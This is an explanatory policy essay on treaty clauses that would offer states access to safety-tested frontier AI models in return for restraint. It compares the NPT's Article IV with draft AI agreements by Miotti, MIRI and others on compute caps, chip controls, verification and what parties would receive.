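# Treaty clauses that offer states access to safety-tested frontier AI models in return for restraint

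## What an access clause is and the bargain behind it

An access clause is a treaty provision that entitles a party to use artificial intelligence (AI) models built in another state. Some proposals for an international AI agreement would offer a state this access in return for agreeing not to develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability in existence at the time. That state is the restraining party. The models it may use are vetted models, meaning frontier models that have passed the safety tests the agreement requires before anyone shares them. The supplier is the company or body that runs a model and serves it to users. The supplier state is the state whose companies or agencies build the models and whose law governs their export.

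The trade looks possible because the two sides want different things. A government that wants AI in its hospitals, tax offices and software firms may not much care where the model was trained. Governments that worry about accidents, misuse or a race between developers care a good deal about how many states are training frontier models. But the restraining state has to make its sacrifice early, by leaving data centres unbuilt and letting its specialists go elsewhere, and would need time to reverse it, while the supplier state provides access day by day and could stop at any time.

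### Training, weights and control

Training a model and running it are separate activities. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a large cluster of specialised chips and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes weights as the parameters that encode a system's core intelligence. Running the finished model means applying the weights to a user's request, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, alter it or strip out its safeguards without asking the developer. The Biden administration responded to this concern in an export rule issued in its last days, which covered the storage of advanced weights as well as the sale of chips and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close US allies. By May 2025 the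 Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule.

Many users never hold a model's weights. They send requests over a network through an application programming interface (API), and the supplier's computers run the model and return the answer. The supplier keeps the weights, can see the requests, and can refuse to serve a customer or a whole country. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists the states that major suppliers excluded in January 2025. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela or parts of Ukraine, and Anthropic's exclusions for Claude also included Libya and Myanmar.

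A state that receives a model's weights can keep using the model after breaking its promise of restraint, so the provider has to trust the state. If the state receives only API access, it has to trust the provider, which could end the service even if the state keeps its promise.

Few states can build frontier AI models. As of January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts US models about seven months ahead of China's. Chips are harder to obtain than the buildings that house them. Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned build time for a gigawatt-scale data centre, and about four months as the fastest completed build of any frontier facility. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, notes that one Taiwanese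 company, TSMC, makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography tools needed to produce them.

This scarcity applies to frontier models, not to any fixed level of ability. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model of given performance falls about tenfold every two years. A model that only two countries can build today may be within reach of dozens a few years later. The drafter of a promise to stay away from the frontier therefore has to decide whether the treaty's limit stays fixed or rises as the frontier advances.

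### The nuclear bargain

The idea has a precedent in the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article II, each party without nuclear weapons agrees not to receive them, "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek help in making them. Article III requires these states to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Article IV contains most of what these states get in return. Its first paragraph preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they respect Articles I and II. The second commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" and gives them the right to take part in it. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help to develop peaceful applications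 further, with due regard for the needs of developing regions.

Article IV of the NPT sounds generous, but it obliges nobody to deliver anything specific. Goodman (2026), a retired US State Department official who worked on every NPT review cycle since 1995, writes in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that the vagueness was deliberate. Several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out rights to fuel technology and duties to supply nuclear fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The United States told the others that the promised exchange would not override its export controls or intellectual property law, or compel suppliers to provide anything. The scope of the right is also unclear. Pandey (2026) notes in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the Inalienable Right to Nuclear* that Article IV neither recognises a right to enrich uranium nor forbids enrichment.

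Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear technology, which means other parties may not treat a civil reactor as a breach of the treaty. A promise of supply would go further by obliging a named party to provide a specific thing. Without such a promise, if a supplier turns a buyer down, the buyer has a grievance, but no particular party is obliged to supply it.

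Article V of the NPT sets out a more specific obligation than Article IV. It concerns peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for projects such as digging canals. It commits the parties to make the benefits available to states without nuclear weapons on a non-discriminatory basis, through an international body in which those states have adequate representation. The charge for the explosive devices must be "as low as possible and exclude any charge for research and development". Article V became a dead letter as interest in nuclear excavation faded, but its wording is still a better starting point for an AI access clause than Article IV's, because it specifies what is to be supplied, through what channel and on what basis it is priced.

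The weakness of Article IV would also matter more in an AI treaty. An NPT party gives up bombs but remains free to build reactors, so that freedom is worth something to it. A state that accepts restraint on AI gives up building what it wants to use. If it received only a right to "peaceful AI", it could lawfully use frontier models, but nobody would have to provide them. The closer nuclear parallel is President George W. Bush's 2004 proposal to give countries reliable access to reactor fuel if they renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Goodman reports that some countries suspected the proposal was an attempt to take away a right they already had.

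States have received nuclear assistance despite the treaty's weak wording. According to Goodman, the IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50 percent more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain. Over the same period, nuclear power spread from six countries to more than 30. Goodman concludes that states should argue less about rights and do more practical work together, which these figures partly support. But donors and exporters chose to provide this assistance, and a state that accepts restraint would be unwise to assume that AI companies will do the same. Developing countries also still complain that export controls infringe their rights. The treaty's 2026 review conference closed without agreement on substance, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The Arms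 Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) records general support for peaceful use alongside disputes over the Middle East and Iran's nuclear programme.

### How the idea reached AI

In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership that would buy or build advanced AI systems and distribute them. They based the idea partly on Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries, and argued for it mainly on international development grounds. More speculatively, they suggested that states could earn membership, and access to the Collaborative's safe technology, by joining a regime of stricter regulation or limits on military AI. They recognized that a general-purpose model capable enough to be useful may also be capable enough to misuse, and that distributing it widely makes it harder to contain.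 To address this, they suggested excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends, or making access conditional on joining the regime.

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, makes the exchange central. Members regulate frontier AI at home, keep chips and dangerous models from outsiders, and share AI's benefits to compensate one another for the burden of the first two commitments. Recipients could choose from a menu that includes subsidised access to deployed frontier models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, and cash. O'Keefe warns that the package must be robust to defection, because a state that leaves with model weights and chips would defeat its purpose. Members promise to regulate development, but they do not promise to abstain from it. An access clause that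 requires restraint is more demanding, so it presumably has to offer more in return.

Other proposals set different terms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes advanced chips the reward and would bar states without a certified regulatory regime from importing them. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue for "NPT+", a non-proliferation regime combined with norms of use. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) notes that NPT+ also includes benefit-sharing, and that any such club risks sharpening the divide between those who have the technology and those who do not. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, the failed US proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, as a way to lock in American dominance, and Hatz relays the warning that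 AI proposals that freeze one country's lead are likely to be received the same way.

Some critics would drop the nuclear model altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is useful almost everywhere, that no input to it is as controllable as enriched uranium, and that its strategic value rises by degrees, whereas a state either has the bomb or does not. Hatz replies that an analogy can still show what will fail. The point about degrees matters most for an access clause, because a model that is a year out of date may leave its users well behind their competitors, whereas a reactor that old still makes electricity. The objection about inputs matters too, because if states can get good models elsewhere, a supplier that promises access will get less restraint in return.

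Dennis and colleagues give three motives for sharing AI's benefits. The first is economic growth in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop and regulate technology without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical, and covers winning partners, strengthening collective security, drawing states into safety agreements and calming races between developers. The argument about calming races is almost exactly the logic of an access clause. A state that trusts the promise of shared benefits may gain more by cutting its own AI investment than by entering a risky race it would probably lose.

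Sharing AI technology in return for restraint has two possible drawbacks. In some models of AI competition, sharing can narrow the gap between states and lead a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Conditions such as a ban on developing competing models could also undermine self-determination. An access clause imposes this kind of condition even when it is called "benefit-sharing", so it can support growth and safety while undermining the self-determination that some recipients want most.

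### Aid, trade and exchange

States can get foreign AI models without promising any restraint, sometimes as aid. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China was offering free AI to developing countries while its top diplomat called for a global AI cooperation organisation. Dennis and colleagues mention a US partnership that pledged $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries. Donors may hope for goodwill or diplomatic support, but if they end a programme, the recipient has no commitment to be released from.

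Access to AI models is much more often sold through ordinary trade than offered in return for restraint. Governments shape this trade for their own ends. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* describes talks on letting "trusted partners" use advanced US models, partly to build cyber defences against rivals such as China. That purpose does not require any partner to give up its own models. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, comes closer to restraint. It advises the US government to support access to useful AI applications "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning other countries' wish for frontier-scale computing of their own. The hope is that customers will lose interest in building their own, though none of them has promised not to.

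In an exchange, each side keeps its promise because the other does. If access stops, the state that promised restraint can argue that its promise should lapse. If that state secretly starts a training run, the supplier state has grounds to cut it off. Only an exchange needs an access clause in the full sense, though aid and trade affect what the clause is worth. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis; the short summary, not the full study of the same title) notes that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and that API prices are falling fast. A state will not give up much for something it can already download or buy cheaply. It might give up more for an assured supply of the best models, on terms that hold when relations worsen or capacity runs short, which it cannot get through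 downloads or ordinary API purchases.

### The terms a clause must settle

A clause that promises "access to safe AI" and stops there repeats the vagueness of Article IV. To create a debt, the drafter has to fix at least these terms:

- what the restraining party gives up, in words an inspector could apply, and which states qualify for access in return;
- the form of access, which could be an API, a copy of the weights, or licensed hosting, where an approved operator runs the model in the receiving state under the supplier's conditions;
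- which models the clause covers and how large a capability lag it allows, that is, how far a party's model may trail the best one in months or on a capability scale;
- how much use each party gets, and whether it holds a guaranteed share, a fixed percentage of output or capacity that the supplier reserves in advance;
- the price, including any differential pricing, under which poorer buyers pay less than richer ones for the same product;
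- what users may not do with the model, and how much of their activity the supplier may see;
- who may suspend access, on what grounds and with how much notice, and what the restraining party may do if the supply stops.

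## Reading the published drafts: what they promise and what they leave out

No existing AI treaty contains an access clause that a drafter could copy. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on the subject, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Eight of the jurisdictions surveyed negotiated or signed it, but this gave none of them a duty directed at general-purpose models. A drafter looking for wording has to turn to sample agreements written by researchers.

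Two of the fullest published drafts come from people who want to stop the development of the most advanced AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on systems trained with more than a set amount of computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a halt led by the United States and China. In it, superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Neither draft obliges any party to let another use a model. Parties to Miotti's treaty would commit to work on sharing "benefits", which the draft doesn't specify. The MIRI agreement would let parties own and trade chips under supervision.

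### What the verbs commit a state to

A treaty can mention access without entitling any state to it. The preamble to the MIRI draft describes the parties as "seeking to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems". A preamble states aims and helps lawyers interpret the articles that follow, but a state cannot breach it. If every American and Chinese company refused to serve a party, that party could cite the sentence in a dispute about another article, but could not win a claim based on the sentence alone.

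A duty to negotiate requires a state to attend talks, make sincere proposals and consider the other side's, but not to agree. Miotti uses this form several times, requiring parties to negotiate in good faith to set up an international agency, to settle a protocol for outside investigators, and to end any AI arms race, the last in words close to Article VI of the NPT. The nuclear-weapon states have been under that NPT duty since 1970 and still have their arsenals. A state that complains of a breach has to prove bad faith, which is hard against a government with a long record of meetings.

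The MIRI draft gives sales of AI chips between parties a "presumption of approval", which means that the body tracking the chips will normally let a sale go ahead. This doesn't guarantee supply, because the chipmaker can still decline the order or serve a richer customer first.

A duty to supply, which Article IV of the NPT avoids, can be short. For example, a clause could read: "Each supplier state shall ensure that every restraining party can use the vetted models listed in the Annex from the day that party's own restrictions begin." A party could prove a breach with a log of refused requests, without inquiring into the supplier's motives. The words "shall ensure" matter because a treaty binds states, but companies run most of the models. The state would therefore have to pass whatever law makes its companies comply.

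MIRI's draft treaty bans training above the limit by binding companies through their governments. Each party agrees "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to train above it. The draft does not use the same method to require companies to provide anything.

### Miotti's treaty: a ban on use as well as training

Miotti measures a system by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, used to train it. Article II sets a Moratorium Threshold at 10^24 FLOP and requires each party to prohibit civilian and military "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above it.

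The ban on transfer and use matters more for access than the ban on development. No state could supply models above the threshold, because nobody could lawfully run or transfer one. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download. Miotti's Article II would require governments to forbid people to keep their copies. Nobody could lawfully use anything more powerful until the agency proposed in Article VI had lifted the threshold. To do so, the agency would need compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI safely.

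Models below the threshold stay legal, but anyone who develops or uses a system of 10^21 FLOP or more must show that they follow appropriate safeguards. Miotti's examples include information security, numerical risk assessments and outside audits. A health ministry that rented a foreign model in this band would therefore have to meet the requirement itself. The band could also shrink, because parties would review the limits at least once a year and Miotti expects the limits to fall as better algorithms get more out of the same computing. Since the ban covers use, each reduction would take models away from people who already relied on them.

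Article VII, a single sentence, sets out what states would receive. Each party undertakes to "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" so that the potential benefits of safe AI "are distributed globally". Every party owes this duty equally, so no particular state owes anybody a model. The parties must only work towards measures, so a government could probably comply by sending a delegate to a working group every year. The measures need not include AI systems. A fund for rural clinics or cheap medicines discovered with AI would count.

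The treaty mentions an API only in Article IV, which covers emergencies. Parties must prepare and regularly test plans to halt dangerous development or to stop a dangerous model from spreading. Miotti's example of how to stop the spread is to withdraw API access. States would therefore practise cutting users off, but would have no duty to give notice, offer a substitute or restore the service. Immediate withdrawal is reasonable when a model is helping someone make a pathogen, but Miotti's definition of dangerous systems is broad enough to include any that pose severe risks to national security, and the supplier state would presumably decide which ones do.

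A restraining party would have trouble challenging an export ban on lawful models. Article XI lets states add their own regulations on systems below the thresholds, provided these do not interfere with treaty obligations. An export ban would probably pass that test, because the treaty contains no obligation to export. Article XII sends disputes to consultation, and then to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose. No court or panel has jurisdiction unless both sides accept it.

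This treaty is meant to prevent a catastrophe, so it would be unfair to judge it as a supply contract. All parties give up the same thing, so Miotti had less reason to compensate anyone. But a drafter who borrows Article VII for an agreement in which some states build and others abstain would be using it for a purpose it was never meant to serve.

### MIRI's agreement: supervised chips, and models at the owner's discretion

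The draft by Scher and colleagues also sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, but only for new training. Existing models could stay in service, and the commentary describes data centres continuing to run current versions of ChatGPT. The frontier would therefore stay roughly where it was when the agreement took effect, and the best lawful models would mostly be ones that American and Chinese companies already held. The ban applies equally to every party, but a party without such companies would give up the chance to build comparable models while the agreement lasted, and would still need access to existing ones.

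The draft does give parties a definite benefit in hardware, since under Article I only they may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article V requires each party to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The government need not take ownership of the clusters. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

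Article VI presumes approval for chip sales between parties and denial for sales to outsiders. Equipment for making chips gets no presumption of approval, even between parties, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The Executive Council, which governs the agreement, may also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, aiming to allow for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". Under a cap, parties would compete for a fixed supply, and the article has no rule for dividing it.

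The right to hold chips is a positive incentive to join, as Scher and colleagues present it, but much of its value comes from avoiding a penalty. Article XII authorises action against parties and non-parties that pursue superintelligence, beginning with sanctions and extending as a last resort to cyber operations and strikes on AI hardware. According to the commentary, a member can make and possess chips "without a protective response from other states". This matters a good deal to a country with data centres to protect, but a country with few chips and little money gets only permission to buy more.

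Article XIII lets the agreement's technical body test models that parties have trained within the limits. It provides that "Parties will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the model's owner grants access. In context, this provision protects trade secrets during testing and is hard to read as a general ban on sharing. But by default, a party still needs the owner's consent to use somebody else's model, and no other article obliges the owner to give it.

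The explanatory text offers more than the articles do. In a passage on how to attract reluctant states, Scher and colleagues suggest benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". Infrastructure most naturally means chips and data centres, though it could include hosted models. The articles promise neither. In the commentary on Article VI, the drafters note that non-parties could still rent chips remotely, and that parties could go further and bar them from doing so or from using AI models through APIs. Such a ban would make ordinary commercial access a privilege of membership, but a supplier could still refuse a member.

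The draft sets fairly exact terms for one kind of use, adapting a model to local needs. A state that held a copy of an older model could train it further, say on its own language or legal code, without needing approval, so long as the run stayed below 10^22 FLOP, or about a week on sixteen H100s. Between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, it would have to report its code and data beforehand and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Further training of older models beyond 10^23 FLOP would be illegal. Separate research controls would still apply, although the draft permits and encourages AI work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. A drafter could use these numbers in a clause on local adaptation, though the draft's authors call them best guesses.

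### Who would decide

The United States and China, the most likely supplier states, hold most of the power in this draft. They are the first members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Each member can veto the technical body's actions, and amendments take effect once the Council agrees. Other parties may send recommendations, but the Council does not have to adopt them. An access right in this draft would therefore last only as long as the two governments wanted to keep it.

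The same Council handles disputes. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the Council can help to adjudicate. This is admirably fast, but the remedies are extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions and protective action, which all target a state that has done something forbidden and would not restore a service that had been switched off.

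Provisions for cutting off computing power are easier to find. If inspectors cannot verify how a party is using its chips, the chips must be turned off and kept off under observation. Article VII also lists remote deactivation as a possible verification tool, which would let the Council disable chips itself when it could not confirm compliance. A party that agrees to restraint might accept this for clusters capable of training, but it would be more hesitant if the same chips ran its tax system.

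A party that left would also lose its hardware. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must place its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under approved control or have them disabled. Finke, who studies how such agreements should end, recommends only four months, so that members could respond if an outsider began building a rival facility. With either notice period, a party that left because its supplier had cut off access would be worse off under MIRI's rules than one that stayed and accepted the loss of access.

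### A second version, with a wider vote

A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its articles on chips and testing are nearly the same, including the sentence that leaves access up to the model's owner, but its institutions are quite different. Every party has a vote in a conference that sets policy and elects members of the Executive Council. The Council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states from different regions. Amendments to the main text fail if any party votes against them.

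A state negotiating for access would much prefer these rules. With a single vote it could stop the suppliers from amending its rights away, and it could hope for allies on the body that hears disputes. But any one of well over a hundred governments could also block a change that safety required. MIRI's text avoids this by keeping the deciding group small, a choice MIRI defends as faster and more flexible. I expect smaller states to ask for a compromise in which the suppliers control the technical limits but cannot change the access terms alone.

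The website version also has a line on assistance that the MIRI paper lacks. It allows states to make voluntary contributions to several kinds of work, including capacity-building that covers "beneficial uses of safe AI". This is the closest either text comes to paying for anyone's use of AI. The MIRI paper funds the organisation's regular budget through assessed contributions from Executive Council members, which would spare poorer states the expense but would not fund any services for them.

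MIRI has not filled the gap since. A later revision of the paper left the access terms in Articles VI and XIII unchanged. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 covers all fifteen articles, still relies on the November 2025 report, and mentions no entitlement to use another party's models.

### Plans that stop short of treaty articles

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends its own, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would set a computing threshold above which development needs oversight. Government AI safety institutes would test the models, auditors would examine the developers' security and management, and states would have to pause any project that the institutes found unacceptably risky. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing each one used. None of the listed provisions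 offers states access to the tested models.

That omission does less harm than it would in a treaty that halts development. A party to the conditional treaty could keep building frontier models as long as they passed safety tests, so it would have less to be compensated for. But a state too poor to build them gains nothing from that freedom. Scholefield and colleagues recognize the problem and name benefit-sharing and trade as the most promising incentives for joining, but they do not turn either into a provision.

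Their review also describes several other plans. Tolga Bilge's 2023 Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to train models using more than 10^23 FLOP, and would prohibit everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25. The laboratory could thus use up to 250 times as much computing on a model as any state or company outside it. For a country that gives up training in that range, the value of membership would depend heavily on who may use the laboratory's models.

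A treaty could oblige a jointly owned laboratory to serve the parties directly, because they would control it. With a private supplier, a national legislature would first have to compel the company, whose shareholders might prefer richer customers. But the joint laboratory's host government would still control the buildings and the border, so joint ownership would not guarantee access.

In a 2024 proposal for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest a slower route: a framework convention, like the one states used for climate change. Such a convention sets out general commitments, and later agreements called protocols fill in the specific duties. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the plan lists nine possible protocols and makes "realizing and sharing global benefits" one of its objectives. An international laboratory would develop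 models above a tolerable level of risk, and nobody would develop models above an unacceptable level until adequate controls existed.

The framework form suits a subject on which governments disagree and the technology keeps changing, but it is dangerous for an access right. If the restraint applies from the day the convention enters into force and the access protocol has yet to be negotiated, the restraining state must meet its obligation while its partners have only agreed to discuss theirs. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who favour framework conventions for AI, recommend naming the protocols at the outset and setting timetables for negotiating them. That helps, though the supplier loses very little if a deadline is missed. It would be safer for the duties of restraint and access to begin on the same day.

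Other plans use trade as the reward. Robert Trager and colleagues would create an International AI Organisation to certify whether states regulate AI properly. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This could put considerable pressure on outsiders if the United States and China both took part. However, certification would remove a trade barrier and still leave companies to decide whom they serve and at what price. The 2025 plan for an "NPT for AI" applies the same principle to chips.

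The policy essays are in some ways more useful to a drafter than the treaty texts. O'Keefe's menu at least lists its benefits separately, whereas Miotti uses the single word "benefits" for all of them. The separation matters because the benefits have different costs and fail in different ways.

Chinese institutions take a different approach. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes from a programme with leaders at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, and contributors from firms such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. It calls for a system centred on the United Nations, treats equality in developing and applying AI as a matter of inclusiveness, and criticises countries that use export controls to pursue strategic advantage. A government that shares this view may feel that it is already entitled to access,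 and would then see an access clause much as some states saw the American fuel offer of 2004.

### The drafts compared

The table shows how the four texts with identifiable provisions handle the terms that an access clause has to settle. "Silent" means that the provisions contain no rule on that term.

| Term | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Scholefield and colleagues |
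|---|---|---|---|---|
| What parties receive | Good-faith work on sharing "benefits" | Supervised ownership and trade of chips | The same, plus voluntary funding for uses of safe AI | No access provision |
| Eligibility | Benefits to go to the whole world | Parties only, for chips | Parties only, for chips | Silent |
| Form of access to models | Silent | Only as the owner allows | Only as the owner allows | Silent |
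| Capability lag | Silent; use banned above 10^24 FLOP | Silent; new training banned above 10^24 FLOP | Silent; new training banned above 10^24 FLOP | Silent |
| Quantity | Silent | No shares; Council may cap chip production | Silent | Silent |
| Price | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Use limits | Safeguards for users from 10^21 FLOP | Inspectors monitor large chip clusters | Inspectors monitor large chip clusters | Cloud providers identify customers and report computing |
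| Suspension | States must be able to withdraw API access | Chips off if unverifiable, perhaps remotely | Chips off if unverifiable | Pause on unsafe development; silent on users |
| Disputes | Peaceful means the parties choose | Council led by the United States and China | Council of 15 states | Silent |

The drafts devote the most text to terms that a safety regime needs anyway, such as monitoring and the power to stop, and none of them covers price. The entries on capability lag need careful reading, because a ceiling on training limits how good anyone's models can be but doesn't guarantee any party access to the best model under that ceiling. Under either MIRI-style text, a supplier could keep its strongest existing model for domestic customers and sell a much weaker one abroad without breaking any rule.

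General treaty law covers some of what the drafts leave out. Finke explains the rules on leaving a treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that governs how treaties work. Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can withdraw, as the treaty's terms provide or at any time with the consent of all parties. Under Article 56, a state cannot leave a treaty that has no exit provision unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, so omitting an exit clause can make withdrawal harder than the drafters intended.

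No comparable rule sets how many requests a party may send to a model, which version of the model handles them, or how much each request costs. If the treaty doesn't specify these terms, the supplier decides them.

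## Stating what a party gives up and who qualifies

A supplier state owes access only in return for restraint. If the treaty describes that restraint vaguely, the supplier can't tell when it may stop providing access, and the restraining party can't prove that it has earned access. A drafter can cap the computing power used in training, cap the finished model's capabilities, ban particular research, or forbid a state to host AI development by others. These promises leave a party free to do very different things, and some require it to give up far more than others.

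### A cap on training compute

Scher and colleagues would let a party train freely below 10^22 operations, require American and Chinese approval between 10^22 and 10^24, and ban new training above that. In the middle band, the party could use only techniques on an approved list. The ban has exemptions for work such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, so a party could build a very large model for reading X-rays if neither the United States nor China vetoed it.

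This kind of cap is attractive mainly because inspectors can count operations. The draft's definitions also close some obvious loopholes by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as training, and by preventing a party from shrinking its total with lower-precision arithmetic. A drafter should add that successive runs on the same model count together, or a party could avoid the cap by splitting its training into several runs.

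A cap on training compute limits how much computing a party uses, but the supplier state cares about how capable the resulting model is. At the threefold yearly fall in computing needs that Scher and colleagues cite, a model trained at the cap in four years' time would match one that needs 81 times as much computing today. The transformer design behind today's language models alone cut those needs about sevenfold. The draft includes a research ban, binding on everyone, to slow this progress. Under an access treaty, the suppliers would keep finding more efficient methods, and a restraining party that read their papers would be able to train a more capable model under the same cap every year.

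A relative cap would deal with that. The treaty could limit each restraining party to, say, 1 percent of the computing used to train the best vetted model. But suppliers would have to disclose how much computing they used, and the restraining party's limit would depend on what its suppliers chose to build.

### A cap on capability

A more direct approach would be to ban models that can do dangerous things. Finke's examples are AI that can copy itself without help, carry out cyberattacks at a set level, or do a large fraction of today's cognitive work. Under this kind of cap, a party could train models of any size, including an enormous one for weather forecasting, as long as the models lacked the banned capabilities.

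Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability limit too, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. A party could accidentally break its promise and find out only after training the forbidden model. A dishonest party could also train a model to do badly on the known tests. Finke concedes that no one has yet specified capability levels that would withstand deliberate gaming.

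Capability tests work better alongside a compute cap than in place of one. Scher and colleagues propose a technical body that could request copies of a model partway through training and order a pause if worrying abilities appeared. An access clause could adopt this arrangement and specify that a party that pauses when ordered has kept its promise. Otherwise, a country could lose access to frontier models because a model it was training unexpectedly showed such abilities.

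### Banned research and banned hosting

The same draft bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, much cheaper to train, or easier to train without inspectors noticing. It also bans research on better AI chips, but not research on specific applications.

A restraining party probably gives up more under this promise than under any other. The draft forbids teaching, publishing and funding the banned work, so a computer science department would lose courses as well as projects, and its best people would leave. A government can restart a cancelled training run fairly quickly, but it can't rebuild a research community as quickly. The gain to suppliers looks modest. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that even if the leading groups stopped publishing and leaking, outsiders could still learn what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps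 several months behind the frontier. Suppliers who want this promise from others should expect to offer a lot in return.

A promise not to host banned research suits a state that has cheap electricity but no AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their text makes each of the three states responsible for its part in banned research. It covers funding as well as hosting, so a sovereign wealth fund could not pay for a banned laboratory abroad. The state could still host data centres that only run models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares a country that takes in unregulated developers to a tax haven. Turning that business away is a real sacrifice, even for a state that could never train a frontier model itself.

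A compute cap combined with a promise not to host or fund frontier AI development seems a sensible core for most access treaties. Inspectors can check both, and neither would drive researchers out of universities.

### Who has something to give up

The level of the cap largely determines which states could break it, and so which have something to give up. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100 H100 chips, costing around $3 million at the price they quote, would reach 10^24 operations in about 117 days. Almost any government could break a cap at that level if it found the engineers. Several governments have used or considered 10^26 operations as a trigger for extra scrutiny. Reaching that level in the same time would take 10,000 chips costing more than $300 million, which would be beyond most states.

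States that already have frontier developers give up the most and have the least use for anyone else's models, so they are more likely to join as suppliers. Scholefield and colleagues relay a suggestion that sharing models may appeal to leading states that want more of the world market.

An access clause improves safety most when it covers states that could build frontier models but haven't yet. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China stopped development and nobody restrained the rest, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. A handful of governments could plausibly back that developer, so their restraint would change how many frontier programmes exist.

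Well over a hundred states could not build a frontier model today. Access probably appeals to them most, but their restraint changes the least, so a supplier might reasonably ask why it should offer them access in return for not building something they cannot build anyway.

One answer is that these states won't always be unable to build frontier models. If the computing needed to train a given model falls threefold a year and chip prices stay the same, a training run that costs $1 billion now will cost about $4 million in five years. A promise not to build that means nothing at signing may therefore be worth a lot by the time it expires. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that agreements offer benefits to keep states in as well as to attract them. A country that becomes able to build in the fourth year will need a reason to stay. States that can't yet build can also refuse to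 host training runs, which has value from the first day.

A treaty that offers access only to states able to build frontier models also gives other states a reason to acquire that ability. A government with 2,000 chips would be tempted to buy 10,000 before the talks and then offer to stop. The drafter could remove some of this temptation by measuring capacity on a date before negotiations began, but that would reward governments that raced early over those that held back.

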